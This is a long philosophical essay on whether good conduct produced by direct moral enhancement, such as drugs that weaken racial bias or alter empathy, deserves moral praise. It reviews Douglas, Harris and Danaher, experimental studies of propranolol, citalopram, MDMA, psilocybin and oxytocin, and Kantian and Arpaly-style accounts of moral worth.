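# Does Conduct Produced by Direct Moral Enhancement Deserve Moral Praise?

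## What is direct moral enhancement, and what is moral praise for?

Moral enhancement means making people morally better than they would otherwise have been. Parents and teachers have always attempted it. Since 2008 philosophers have argued about whether a drug or a brain intervention could achieve some of the same improvement, and what the result would be worth. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas (2011) invented the example of James, a district court judge in a multi-ethnic area. James grew up in a racist environment and knows that the emotional responses he acquired there still bias him. When the defendant is African-American, he is more inclined to steer the jury towards a guilty verdict or to recommend a harsh sentence. Douglas suggests that a drug could weaken this bias and might thereby morally improve James.

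Suppose James takes it and from then on treats every defendant fairly. The defendants are clearly better off, but it is less clear whether James deserves as much credit for his fair sentences as a colleague with the same upbringing who became fair by reading, arguing and thinking.

### What makes an enhancement direct

Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, holds that a person morally enhances herself if she changes herself in a way that she can reasonably expect to give her better motives, on the whole, than she would otherwise have had. One motive may get worse if the rest improve enough. Because the definition requires only a reasonable expectation, an attempt that fails through bad luck still qualifies. The definition does not mention medicine. By 2011 Douglas had widened it to cover motives or behaviour. The wider definition is the useful one for a dispute about praise because it covers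 a person who behaves better while her motives stay the same.

People disagree about which motives are good. Some philosophers think the best motive is correct moral reasoning, while others put sympathy first. The best motive also depends on the person. A judge needs a certain kind of legal reasoning, a parent needs love, and someone already overwhelmed by sympathy gains nothing from more of it. Douglas avoids this problem by focusing on counter-moral emotions, which interfere with good motives of every plausible kind. His main example is racial aversion, which can skew how a person weighs other people's claims without her noticing and can also stop her from feeling sympathy for them. His second is impulsive aggression, though he grants that aggression may be what the situation requires when one person attacks another in the street. So whether an emotion is counter-moral depends on the person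 and the circumstances. Douglas claims only that weakening some emotions would, under some circumstances, be a moral enhancement.

Direct emotional modulation changes an emotion without first improving the person's reasoning or beliefs. If James's aversion rested on false beliefs about African-Americans, correcting those beliefs might make it fade, but that would be an indirect method. Biomedical interventions can also be indirect. An example would be a pill that sharpened people's thinking, so that they saw through their own stereotypes and became less xenophobic as a result. Douglas points out that John Harris, the bioethicist who became his main critic, would not object to such a pill and would group it with education and wide reading.

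Direct modulation is also possible without medicine. Douglas describes a serial philanderer who keeps breaking his commitments because of sexual desires he would rather not have. He starts avoiding the places where those desires tend to arise, and he might tell his friends that he has given up a certain bar so that he would be embarrassed if they saw him there. Removing the cue keeps the desires from arising, but it teaches him nothing new and corrects no mistake, since he already knew he was behaving badly. In another of Douglas's examples, someone who feels too little sympathy for the global poor sets his television to flash images of poverty too briefly for him to notice, and his sympathy grows.

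The philanderer reasons when he thinks about his weakness and makes a plan, but James also reasons when he decides to take the drug. Douglas's point is that reasoning can lead a person to choose a means without being the means. Deliberative means work through reasoning, reflection, argument or learning, so the person improves because he has thought something through. Anyone who thinks that direct modulation as such makes good conduct less praiseworthy therefore has to say the same of the man who stays away from the bar, and not only of people who take pills. The word "directly" also has a narrower use. Douglas (2015), in *The Morality of Moral Neuroenhancement*, reserves "neuroenhancement" for interventions that change the brain without going through either the person's deliberation or her surroundings, which excludes the philanderer's plan.

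### Conformity and worth

Two businessmen each give the same sum to Oxfam. One wants to improve the world and has concluded that earning a lot and giving much of it away is the best thing he can do. The other wants the tax relief. This example, slightly changed, comes from the philosopher John Danaher's (2013) *Douglas on Moral Enhancement and Superficiality*, a series of blog posts on Douglas's work.

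Oxfam can do as much with the second man's money as with the first's. Both men show what Douglas calls moral conformity, which means doing what the moral reasons support, whatever one's motives. Conformity is full when no alternative has more moral support than the act the person chose. Moral worth, by contrast, is the degree to which a person deserves moral praise for a particular right act or, as Arpaly also puts it in *Moral Worth* (2002), how far the act speaks well of the person who did it. The first donor's gift speaks well of him, but the second donor gave for the tax benefit, so his gift shows little about him.

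People seem to judge this way in ordinary life. Anderson and colleagues (2020), reviewing the psychology of praise, report that people do not find even exceptionally generous acts praiseworthy when they think the motive was self-interest. This is evidence about how people give praise, and they could be wrong about who deserves it. There may also be good reasons to praise the tax-minded donor, such as encouraging him to give again, but the usefulness of praise in influencing behaviour does not show that he deserves it. The dispute over enhancement is about whether praise is deserved.

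An act can therefore be right, useful and permissible without its agent deserving any praise. In a more extreme case from Danaher, a gunman forces someone to give all his money to a worthy charity. The victim's conduct conforms to morality, but nobody would congratulate him on it.

Even if enhancement reduced the praise a person deserves, it might still be the right choice. Douglas separates the moral worth of a trait or an act from its moral desirability, roughly how much moral reason there is for anyone to promote it. His original proposal was about better motives, and he expressly declined to claim that enhancement would make people more praiseworthy. In *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, Gordon and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alison, who could become a better person slowly and by her own efforts. They ask how many people should die or suffer mistreatment in the meantime,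 and suggest that the plausible answer is none. In James's case, the people harmed would be the defendants who come before him while he is still working on himself.

Conversely, James's sentences might deserve full praise even if the drug were a bad idea, say because it also dulled his memory for evidence. If direct means yield less praiseworthy conduct, he would have some reason to prefer deliberation where the two worked equally well, but it would not follow from that alone that he ought to leave his bias in place.

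### How the dispute arose

Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014), in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, trace the debate to two papers in a 2008 special issue of the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*. By April 2014 they had found 85 publications to review. One of the six groups of arguments they describe is about whether the means of moral improvement matter in themselves, and includes the claim that taking a pill is too easy.

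Douglas wrote one of the two founding papers to rebut a specific claim, held by some opponents of enhancement, that it would always be wrong for people to use biomedical technology to enhance themselves, even if it were feasible and legal. A single counterexample would refute this claim. Moral enhancement was a promising one, because a common complaint about enhancement is that it helps the enhanced person at other people's expense, and better motives tend to benefit other people. Douglas imagined a man named Smith who will have some bad motives unless he undergoes an intervention that weakens certain emotions and has no side effects. Smith is free to refuse it, and if he accepts, he does so for the best possible reasons. Douglas concluded that it would probably be permissible for Smith to go ahead, but he did not go so far as to recommend the treatment to the public.

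The other paper, by Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, was far more ambitious. They argued that scientific progress will give small groups, and eventually single individuals, the power to kill millions, and that any large population will contain a few people who want to. Cognitive enhancement would speed up the science and so increase the danger, unless moral enhancement went with it. They thought that safe moral enhancements should be compulsory if they were ever developed, though they admitted that none were in sight. Praise hardly matters to this argument, because if moral enhancement averts a catastrophe, people survive whether or not anyone deserves credit for it.

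Harris criticised both papers, although he had long defended human enhancement in general. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010; in print 2011) held that the only reliable methods of moral improvement are socialisation, education, parental supervision and broad forms of cognitive enhancement. He thought racial aversion probably rests on false beliefs rather than being a brute reaction like a fear of spiders, and that the most obvious remedy is reasoning and education. He also worried that a treatment blunt enough to weaken bad aversions would weaken good ones, such as the aversion we should feel towards someone who tortures the people we love. Finally, he feared that moral enhancement would threaten what he called, after Milton, the "freedom to fall", without which he saw no virtue in doing right.

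Douglas replied twice. In the 2011 article that introduced James, he cited psychological studies in which implicit racial bias did not correlate with stereotyped beliefs and could be strong where such beliefs were weak. He argued that even where false beliefs do cause an aversion, a treatment need not target those beliefs. Painkillers relieve pain without removing its source, and therapists reduce a fear of spiders by gradual exposure, whether or not the patient stops believing the spiders are poisonous. He took the worry about blunt instruments more seriously and conceded that attempts at enhancement could backfire. Still, he thought Harris had shown only that direct modulation is sometimes impermissible, which hardly anyone would deny.

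Harris also suspected that, even if the drug worked reliably and had no side effects, the improvement would be superficial, and some deeper kind of moral improvement would be missing or weaker. In *Enhancing Moral Conformity and Enhancing Moral Worth*, Douglas (2013; in print 2014) asked whether the concept of moral worth could justify this suspicion. He compared direct and deliberative means on the assumption that both raise a person's moral conformity by the same amount, so any remaining difference would have to be in how much praise the conduct deserves.

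*What Do We Have to Lose?* (2019) attributes to Harris the view that a moral decision must result from a rational process that meets standards of evidence and justification. On that view, some enhanced conduct would not involve moral decisions at all, even if it made the world less violent, which is a harsher verdict than calling it superficial. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), Harris was still arguing with Persson and Savulescu about what counts as a moral enhancement.

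### The argument from moral worth

With the terms in place, the case for giving enhanced conduct less praise is short. It follows Danaher's reconstruction fairly closely:

1. How much moral praise a right act deserves depends in part on the psychological process that led to it.
2. An act that comes about through deliberation on the moral reasons for it deserves more praise than an equally good act that comes about in a way that bypasses such deliberation.
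3. Direct emotional modulation improves conduct by bypassing deliberation.
4. So the conduct it produces deserves less praise than equally good conduct that a person reaches by deliberative means.

The example of the two donors supports the first step much more than the second. The man who gives for tax reasons may have deliberated for weeks with an accountant, but he lacks concern for anything that makes the gift a good one. The third step also needs care. The drug bypasses James's deliberation when it weakens his aversion, but he still has to hear the evidence and decide on a sentence, and he can think about fairness while he does it. A defender of the argument therefore has to say which feature of deliberation earns praise, and why a person loses that feature when a drug is among the causes of his act.

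The literature offers four grounds for moral praise. The first is motive. Kant held that a praiseworthy act must come from the motive of duty, which means doing the right thing because it is right. On this view, weakening an emotion does not supply that motive. The second is origin, which requires that a person's reasons start with him, or that deliberation run all the way back through the history of the act. The third is reliability, the idea that someone who does right only because circumstances happen to be favourable deserves little credit. The fourth is effort, based on the common feeling that good conduct deserves more praise when it is harder to achieve.

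Douglas says in his abstract that he assesses three attempts of this kind, all inspired by Kant, and that all three fail. Danaher counts four arguments in the same paper, probably because he treats the first two grounds, motive and origin, separately. But he presents the argument from origin as a stronger successor to the argument from motive. If an enhanced person might act from duty after all, the objector then asks where that motive came from. If Douglas treats these as two stages of a single attempt, his total is three.

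## What do drugs that alter emotions do to moral conduct?

Douglas's judge takes a drug that weakens one bad emotion, and his sentences become fair. Actual experiments have been more modest. In most, healthy volunteers took a single dose of a drug and then did a task with some connection to morality. In *The experimental psychology of moral enhancement*, the psychologists Terbeck and Francis (2018) recall that they ran their own studies to learn how the brain produces moral decisions and were not thinking about moral enhancement at the time.

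The tasks measure different things. A drug might change what someone thinks about a story, how readily she links a face with a nasty word, what she feels for a stranger, or what she will give up to help one. Only the last is conduct, which is what the dispute over praise is about.

### Judgements about stories

Many of the studies use the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In one version, flipping a switch would send it down a track where it would kill one person instead. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. People approve of flipping the switch much more often than pushing the man, and one influential explanation is that pushing someone provokes a stronger emotional reaction.

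In 2010 the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and her colleagues tested whether citalopram, an antidepressant that prolongs the action of the brain chemical serotonin, would change these judgements. According to a summary by NEJM, the medical publisher, 24 healthy volunteers took citalopram, a placebo and atomoxetine on separate occasions. Atomoxetine acts on noradrenaline instead of serotonin. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) reports that citalopram made people less willing to approve of harming one person to save many, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid, as on the footbridge. Nearly all of the effect came from volunteers who scored high on empathy to begin with.

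Propranolol, a beta-blocker that doctors prescribe for high blood pressure and anxiety, shifted judgements the same way. Terbeck's team gave volunteers 20 dilemmas, and those on the drug found up-close harms less acceptable than those on placebo did. This was surprising because, if emotion stops people from approving of such harms, a drug that dampens emotional arousal should make them approve more. Terbeck and Francis suggest that propranolol may have lowered aggression and so made people more averse to harm.

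Whether either change is an improvement depends on whether it is right to push the man. Harris and Sarah Chan went further and argued that serotonin was a "moral de-enhancer". They gave the example of Jasper Schuringa, who overpowered a terrorist on Flight 253, and asked whether he would have done so if he had been averse to harming others. *Normal Human Variation*, a reply to them, points out that the dilemmas involve harm to innocent people and often have no agreed answer. Almost everyone thinks Schuringa did the right thing, and the passengers who stayed in their seats were simply afraid. The reply seems correct, but if so, supporters of enhancement cannot use the dilemma results to show that citalopram would make anyone kinder, just as critics cannot use them to show that it would have kept Schuringa in his seat.

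Brain stimulation can also change moral judgements. In *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial stimulation*, Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010) used magnetic pulses to disrupt a region near the right ear that people rely on to work out what others believe and intend. One group received the pulses before judging stories and another while judging them, and participants rated each act from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible). The groups had only eight and twelve people, as Live Science's *Morality Altered by Brain Stimulation* reports. Compared with stimulation elsewhere on the head, disrupting this region led people to give less weight to intentions and to judge failed attempts at harm, such as an unsuccessful poisoning, more leniently.

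*Rapid rTPJ-driven signals encode malicious intentions during implicit moral evaluation* (2025) supports the idea that the region handles intentions, although it does not repeat the 2010 test. Cenka, Spaccasassi and colleagues combined magnetic pulses with recordings of the brain's electrical activity, and concluded that early signals from the region are pivotal when people judge an act by its intent.

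### Automatic associations

*Propranolol reduces implicit negative racial bias* (Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues, 2012) reports the experiment closest to James's case. In it, 36 white volunteers took either 40 mg of propranolol or a placebo. The volunteers first rated how warmly they felt towards various groups, including black and white people. Two hours after the dose they took the implicit association test, in which people use two keys to sort black and white faces and pleasant and unpleasant words. The score reflects how much slower people are when black faces share a key with pleasant words than when white faces do.

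The average score was 1.02 on placebo and 0.26 on propranolol, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call large. About a third of the propranolol group were quicker with the pairings that went against the bias, compared with nobody in the placebo group. The warmth ratings did not differ. These results fit Douglas's argument because they suggest that an automatic bias can change while a person's stated attitudes do not. A later review, *Noradrenaline effects on social behaviour, intergroup relations, and moral decisions*, reports that the correlation between implicit and explicit measures is usually less than about 0.15, consistent with the studies Douglas had cited against Harris.

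This result calls for caution. In raw response times, most of the narrowing came from slower answers on the biased pairings and the rest from faster answers on the others, and neither difference was statistically significant by itself. The psychologist Chris Chambers warned, in comments collected by the Science Media Centre, that the drug might have altered automatic processing in general or produced the effect by slowing the heart rate. In Terbeck's study, overall response times did not differ significantly between the groups, which is some evidence against a general slowdown.

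In *β-Adrenoceptor blockade modulates fusiform gyrus activity*, the same team (Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues, 2015) repeated the test inside a brain scanner, with 40 white volunteers and the same 40 mg dose. They again found a lower implicit score and no change in explicit prejudice. Neither study tested whether a lower score leads to fairer treatment. Even if the test predicts discrimination to some extent, a drug could lower the score without reducing discrimination.

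Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and social attachment, seems to have a less welcome effect on people's associations. Terbeck and colleagues describe an experiment that Carsten De Dreu's group published in 2011, in which Dutch participants took versions of the same test with Arab or German names for the other group. Those who had taken oxytocin linked their own group more strongly with good things. If that result is right, a drug can make people warmer towards their own group in a way that leaves outsiders relatively worse off.

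### Feelings for other people

MDMA (ecstasy) has a reputation for making its users feel close to everyone. Peled-Avron, Aday and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analytic analysis of the acute effects of MDMA on empathy*, pooled placebo-controlled trials in healthy people. In the empathy test they analysed, participants look at photographs of people in emotional situations, say what each person is feeling, and rate how strongly they feel for that person. Across four studies and 102 participants, MDMA raised the feeling ratings by 0.29 standard deviations, a small effect, but did not improve people's ability to name the emotion. In a larger set of studies with a different task, it made people somewhat worse at recognising fear in faces. Recognition of anger also fell on average, but this average is hard to interpret because results varied widely between studies and there were signs of small-study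 bias.

Psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms, may have a longer effect on feeling. In *Psilocybin increases emotional empathy in patients with major depression*, Jungwirth, von Rotz and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned depressed patients to a single dose of 0.215 mg per kilogram or a placebo. All the patients received the same psychological support, and 51 were included in the analysis. For at least two weeks, the psilocybin group felt more for the people in the photographs than the placebo group did. Eight days after the dose, the difference was 1.12 points on a nine-point scale, or 0.66 standard deviations. Again, the patients got no better at identifying what others felt.

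The photographs of happy people accounted for most of this. For photographs of people in distress, the difference between the groups was not significant. That is a problem for anyone who hopes psilocybin will produce compassion, because the man in Douglas's example who wants to feel more for the global poor needs to respond to suffering. However, *Modulation of Social Cognition via Hallucinogens and “Entactogens”* (Preller and Vollenweider, 2019) reports that an earlier study in healthy volunteers found an immediate rise in empathy for both pleasant and unpleasant emotions, so it is still unclear whether psilocybin increases empathy for people in distress.

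In the few trials that checked, drugs that increased emotional empathy did not change people's moral judgments. Preller and Vollenweider report that neither 75 mg of MDMA nor 0.215 mg per kilogram of psilocybin changed people's answers to moral dilemmas. *Catalyst for change*, a 2025 systematic review, lists a trial in which psilocybin increased emotional empathy but did not affect moral decisions. The review rates the trial's risk of bias as "some concerns".

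### Choices that cost something

Oxytocin became famous through an experiment in which people played a game with real money. An investor decides how much to send to a stranger, the experimenter triples it, and the stranger decides how much to send back. According to *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits*, investors in the original experiment sent more after taking oxytocin through the nose.

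The general claim that oxytocin increases trust has not held up. A 2015 review counted six failures to replicate it, according to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*. The original paper's senior author then joined a large preregistered replication, and in 2020 the team reported that the simple hypothesis that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed". Another experiment had measured trust by how securely people closed an envelope containing confidential information about themselves, and had found one of oxytocin's largest apparent effects on behaviour. In *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015) had already tried twice to reproduce that effect and failed, although their samples were large enough to detect an effect of the original size. They could not rule out a small one. None of these replications tested De Dreu's finding about in-group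 favouritism.

Even if a drug reliably increased trust, that would not clearly be a moral improvement. Sending money to someone who will keep it may be unwise, and an investor may send more only because he expects a better return.

The strongest evidence about costly conduct comes from an experiment with electric shocks. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) gave 89 healthy people either 30 mg of citalopram or a placebo. They adjusted the shocks so that each person found them mildly painful. Each participant then made 172 choices between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer. The participant always received the money, but the shocks went sometimes to the participant and sometimes to an anonymous stranger. At the end, the computer picked one choice and carried it out. Neither the stranger nor the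 experimenters knew who had chosen what, so participants had little to gain from looking kind.

The researchers fitted a simple model to the choices. If we leave out a correction for people's tendency to mind losses more than they enjoy gains, it is

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Here ΔV is how attractive it is to switch from the default option to the alternative, Δm is the extra money and Δs is the number of extra shocks. The harm-aversion parameter κ ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, a person accepts any number of shocks for profit, and as κ approaches 1, she will pay more and more to prevent a single shock. Each participant had one κ for her own pain and another for the stranger's.

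People on placebo demanded about 44p to give the stranger one more shock and 35p to take one themselves. People on citalopram demanded 73p and 60p. Over the whole task, those on citalopram gave the stranger 35 fewer shocks and themselves 30 fewer. Pain thresholds did not change. Lighter people, who received more of the drug for their weight, showed a larger effect, which makes it more likely that the drug was responsible. The researchers also varied whether people had to press a key to add shocks or to remove them, and found that citalopram did not produce the effect merely by making people slower to act.

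In a parallel study of 86 people, Crockett and colleagues tested 150 mg of levodopa, which raises dopamine levels. People on placebo were more reluctant to hurt the stranger than to hurt themselves, and levodopa reduced that difference. People on levodopa chose about ten more shocks for the stranger than people on placebo did. The effect was weaker than citalopram's, but it suggests that a common medicine might also make conduct slightly worse.

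Other costly choices are harder to judge morally. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing, so anyone who turns down an unfair offer loses money by doing so. Siegel and Crockett report that citalopram made people accept more offers, although they still judged the unfair ones unfair, and that lowering serotonin made people reject more. *Psilocybin and MDMA reduce costly punishment in the Ultimatum Game* (Gabay, Carhart-Harris and colleagues, 2018) reports fewer rejections with both drugs, though the 19 people in the psilocybin study knew what they were taking. One could admire the extra forbearance, or complain that the drugs make people less willing to stand up to unfairness at their own expense.

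The evidence that MDMA makes people more generous is weak. In *Acute effects of MDMA on trust, cooperative behaviour and empathy*, 25 people took 100 mg on one day and a placebo on another. They felt closer to others on MDMA, but it did not significantly change how they behaved in games of trust and cooperation. Preller and Vollenweider describe more altruistic allocations among men at a higher dose, 125 mg. They also describe another task in which altruism increased towards friends but not strangers. *Oxytocin receptor gene variations and socio-emotional effects of MDMA* pooled several MDMA studies and found a shift towards generosity that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.08).

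### Obstacle, motive or attention

Different drugs might improve people's behavior in different ways. One might remove an emotion that kept a person from acting on convictions she already held, another might give her a new motive, and a third might help her notice something she used to miss. The arguments about praise treat these cases differently, so it matters which of them the experiments resemble.

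Propranolol seems to remove an obstacle. The volunteers' stated attitudes stayed the same while an automatic reaction weakened, which is roughly what Douglas imagines for James. But in brain scans, white volunteers who had taken propranolol showed less activity in response to black faces in the fusiform gyrus, a region involved in recognising faces and sorting people into social categories. So the drug may have changed what they noticed, by altering how strongly they registered that a face belonged to another group. Terbeck and colleagues also could not tell whether the drug reduced hostility to the other group, favouritism towards the volunteers' own, or both.

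Citalopram seems to make people give more weight to pain, which they already cared about. In 2013 Siegel and Crockett proposed that serotonin increases the value people place on what happens to others. The shock experiment does not fit this proposal neatly, because citalopram raised the price participants put on their own pain by about as much as the price they put on a stranger's. Crockett and colleagues concluded that the drug probably affects how people weigh bad outcomes against good ones in general. Someone on citalopram who spares a stranger may therefore be more cautious about anyone's pain, rather than more concerned about other people in particular.

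MDMA may improve a person's motives, but it also reduces her attention to others. She may feel slightly more for a frightened stranger, but she is also a little less likely to notice the stranger's fear. The magnetic stimulation affected only attention, or something close to it, by making people give less weight to what an agent had intended. Stimulation that made someone give more weight to intentions might make her a fairer judge of others without making her care more about them.

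### How far off is the moral pill?

James's drug has to work for years, but researchers have observed nearly all of these effects only in the hours after one dose. The psilocybin trial followed patients for two weeks, but it tested their empathy only with photographs and did not measure how they treated anyone. Siegel and Crockett mention an experiment in which two weeks of citalopram made people less selfish in a cooperation game. This is closer to the evidence needed, although players may cooperate because they expect their partner to. Terbeck and Francis cite speculation that propranolol's effect on aggression would fade with time while its effect on the heart continued. *Therapeutic modulation of empathy*, a 2026 review, describes benefits of MDMA that are closely tied to the therapeutic setting and do not carry over to unsupervised use.

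People's answers to hypothetical dilemmas are a poor guide to what they do. In a virtual-reality version of the footbridge problem that Terbeck and Francis describe, most people pushed the man, while most people who read the same problem as text refused to endorse pushing him. Terbeck and Francis also stress that experiments report averages. A drug that lowers a group's average bias may not lower a particular judge's, and he would have no easy way to tell whether it had.

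Extra empathy does not necessarily lead to better choices either. *Moral Neuroenhancement* (2017) cites Thomas Schelling's example of a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas. The public would send her many small donations, but hardly anyone would be upset by a tax shortfall that let hospitals decline and caused a few more preventable deaths. A drug that strengthened people's response to the girl could make their giving less fair.

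People's reasons are even harder to identify. In the shock experiment, people on citalopram gave up more money to prevent pain, and κ measures how much. They may have thought the stranger's pain mattered more, or they may have found the prospect of causing pain unpleasant and wanted to avoid that feeling. We can't tell which from the experiment. Better designs can exclude some motives. In *A causal role for right temporo-parietal junction in signaling moral conflict*, participants chose whether to take money when doing so would also benefit a bad organisation, and an observer could see only half of their choices. Comparing the two halves shows how much people care about their reputation. But someone who behaves well in private might still be avoiding guilt, following a habit or acting from principle, and all three would produce the same data.

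The drugs closest to a moral pill are used in clinics. *Moral Neuroenhancement* regards the laboratory studies as largely contrived and finds more realistic evidence in the use of methylphenidate or lithium to reduce aggression in violent offenders with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and in children with conduct disorder. Doctors have also given convicted sex offenders drugs that lower sexual desire. The emotions and impulses these treatments weaken resemble Douglas's example of impulsive aggression more than his example of racial aversion. Critics dispute whether the treatments improve anyone morally or merely control behaviour. A man who stops hitting people after taking lithium conforms better to morality, but the drop in violence does not show whether he now refrains because he sees that hitting people is wrong.

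## Can a person whose emotions were altered act for the right reasons?

If asked why he no longer hits people, the man on lithium might say that hitting hurts them and that he has no right to do it, or just that he doesn't feel like it any more. John Harris would not accept the second answer as a moral one. In a passage quoted in *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* (Pavarini, McKeown and Singh, 2018), he argues that people who claim to act morally must always be ready to give a reasoned defence of what they do. "I just felt like it" is not a defence, and Harris doubts that it is even a respectable reply.

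Harris thinks of morality as a judgement about what is best all things considered, and feelings can get in the way of it. Sometimes a person ought to hurt someone, as Schuringa did on Flight 253, and Harris worries that greater empathy would make people less likely to do so. In remarks that Douglas quotes, Harris also compares being moral with being scientific. Nobody can do science by accident, even if they discover something important that way, because doing science means forming hypotheses and looking for evidence against them. He thinks altering someone's emotions is more like threatening them with punishment, in that it may make bad behaviour less likely without making the person more moral.

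Being able to justify an act is not enough to deserve praise for it. If Harris asks only that people be able to justify what they do, James meets that requirement, because the drug doesn't stop him from saying, or believing, that two defendants with the same record who committed the same crime should get the same sentence. But the donor who gives to Oxfam for the tax relief could also give an excellent defence of donating to Oxfam, even though it wouldn't be his reason for giving. To deserve praise, a person must also have acted on the justification, or on something close to it, and philosophers disagree about what that something is.

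### Duty or compassion

Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges fair prices because an honest reputation is good for business. The shopkeeper acts rightly but earns no praise, because he lacks the motive of duty. Kant also imagines a man who used to help people out of sympathy, until his own grief left him with no feeling for them. The man makes himself help anyway, purely from duty, and Kant says his action has genuine moral worth only now. That seems hard on the man's earlier kindness, but there is a good reason for it, since sympathy can lead a person to do wrong, while someone who wants to do what is right has a reason to stop when an act would be wrong.

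Kantians usually add a condition about knowledge. Jessica Isserow (2020) points out in *Moral Worth: Having it Both Ways* that someone who settled moral questions by tossing a coin or reading her horoscope would not seem particularly praiseworthy, however much she wanted to do right.

Arpaly argues that wanting to do right is neither sufficient nor necessary for praise. To show that it isn't sufficient, she imagines Ron, an extremist who believes that killing is wrong only when the victim is a fellow Jew. Ron would very much like to kill Tamara, but he refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. He does the right thing, but Tamara's being Jewish is not what makes killing her wrong, so Arpaly gives him no credit.

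Arpaly uses Huckleberry Finn to show that wanting to do right isn't necessary. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. He thinks it over, decides that he ought to turn Jim in, and finds that he can't. Arpaly grants that on some explanations of this, Huck would deserve no praise. If he had merely given in to a primitive reflex, like the human fondness for animals with big eyes, he would not have acted for a reason at all. On her reading, though, Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself through their time on the raft, although he never puts that conclusion into words. He is reluctant to turn Jim in because of Jim's humanity, which is also what makes it right to help him.

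On this view a person deserves praise when she responds to the features that make her act right, whether or not she thinks of it as right. Julia Markovits defends a similar view. As Isserow reports it, someone who runs into a burning house because a child will otherwise suffer and die is acting on a reason that any plausible moral theory recognises. Markovits accepts that a person's acts could have moral worth even if she had no beliefs about right and wrong. But the rescuer has to care about the child for the child's own sake, so someone who goes in to impress the neighbours deserves no praise.

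Arpaly also thinks that stronger concern deserves more praise. She suggests judging the strength of a person's concern by what the person notices, what upsets her, and how much it takes to stop her from acting on it. Intense feeling at the moment is different, since a thirsty person may want a drink more vividly than she wants her friends to be well. Someone who gives to charity because the phone rang on a Sunday morning and her credit card was within reach may be acting for a moral reason, but she doesn't care very much.

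Huck is a problem for Harris because, if asked to justify himself, Huck would have said that he was weak and a bad boy. If he deserves praise anyway, a person can deserve it without being able to defend what he did. Harris could answer that Huck has good instincts but is not yet a full moral agent. Isserow partly agrees, since she suspects that a young boy lacks the maturity to act from duty or against it. But she takes this as a reason to recognise other praiseworthy motives as well, because we want to be able to credit children with moral achievements.

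### Schmuck Finn

Both views leave out people who seem to deserve praise. Kant's view leaves out someone who carries an elderly man's groceries to his car out of compassion. It also has trouble with Bernard Williams's example of a man who can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning. If he saves his wife only after concluding that morality permits it, something seems wrong with their relationship. Isserow (2022) calls these problems "one feeling too few" and "one thought too many" in *Doubts about Duty as a Secondary Motive*.

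Some Kantians, among them Barbara Herman and Marcia Baron, respond that duty can stay in the background, limiting what a person does from other motives. Suppose Beth helps her friend John move house because she is fond of him, but would have stayed away if her medical skills had been needed at a disaster nearby. Affection motivates her to help, and duty limits when she acts on it. Isserow doubts that this works. If Beth checks her plans against duty, she seems to have the same extra thought that spoiled the husband's rescue. If duty is more like a burglar alarm, which goes off only when she is about to do wrong, then on most days it does nothing, and it is hard to see why she should get credit on those days for having it.

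Arpaly and Markovits face a different counterexample, which Isserow calls Schmuck Finn. Schmuck has the same upbringing as Huck, but he has read some moral philosophy, and its arguments have convinced him that slavery and racism are wrong. But he still looks down on people of other races and can't bring himself to value Jim's freedom for its own sake. His wish to do what is right narrowly outweighs his aversion, so he helps Jim escape.

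Schmuck is close to what James would be if he sentenced fairly without the drug. Harris writes that the important thing about our prejudices is to recognise them, learn to be ashamed of them and above all not act on them, and Schmuck does this. Yet his motive is the one that Arpaly considers insufficient. Isserow thinks Schmuck deserves praise because he acts conscientiously: he steps back from his feelings, asks whether he ought to have them, and refuses to act on those he concludes he should not have.

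Arpaly suggests that when we praise people for following their conscience, we are really praising a more concrete concern we assume they have, such as a concern for honesty. Isserow designed the case of Schmuck to rule out this explanation, and it mostly succeeds. But she also says a conscientious person must at least recognise that other people's interests matter and that they can make claims on her. This requirement makes Schmuck more than a rule-follower, but it also brings him closer to the kind of person Arpaly admires.

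Isserow concludes that a right act can have moral worth whether the person did it because it was right or in response to whatever made it right, and that neither motive is better as such. This seems the most plausible of the three views, mainly because the alternatives require us to withhold praise from either Huck or Schmuck.

### The motive-of-duty argument

An opponent of enhancement can now state the argument from motive. In Danaher's version, slightly reworded, it goes:

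1. A right act deserves moral praise only if the person does it from the motive of duty.
2. When a moral enhancement technology produces a right act, the person does not do it from the motive of duty.
3. So right acts that such technologies produce do not deserve moral praise.

Anyone who thinks Huck deserves praise will reject the first step. Danaher is willing to grant it but disputes the second, a claim about what goes on in people's minds after treatment that nobody can settle for every treatment at once.

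The conclusion that enhanced conduct deserves no praise is also stronger than Harris needs, since the complaint about superficiality requires only that it deserve less. An opponent could say that thinking hard about what they owe to others sometimes leads people to care about doing right, whereas taking a drug that weakens racial aversion does not tend to. That may well be true, but it gives deliberation an advantage only for people who don't already care about doing right, and James does care.

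### Removing an obstacle

Danaher tests the second step with a case from Douglas's article on moral worth. Andrew is a doctor in a multiracial community who grew up in a racist household and has a deep aversion to treating non-white patients. He knows the aversion is immoral, but he can't get rid of it. Then a brain scan locates the circuit responsible, magnetic stimulation disrupts it, and he begins to treat all his patients properly.

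The objection is that the stimulation changed Andrew's feelings but not his reasons for acting. Danaher replies that a change in feelings may be all Andrew needed. If he already knew what morality required and wanted to do it for that reason, his aversion stood in his way, and removing it frees him to act from duty. If he only ever wanted the fees, he will now treat more patients for the fees, and he deserves no more praise than Kant's shopkeeper. The treatment is the same in both cases, so it can't determine whether Andrew acts from duty.

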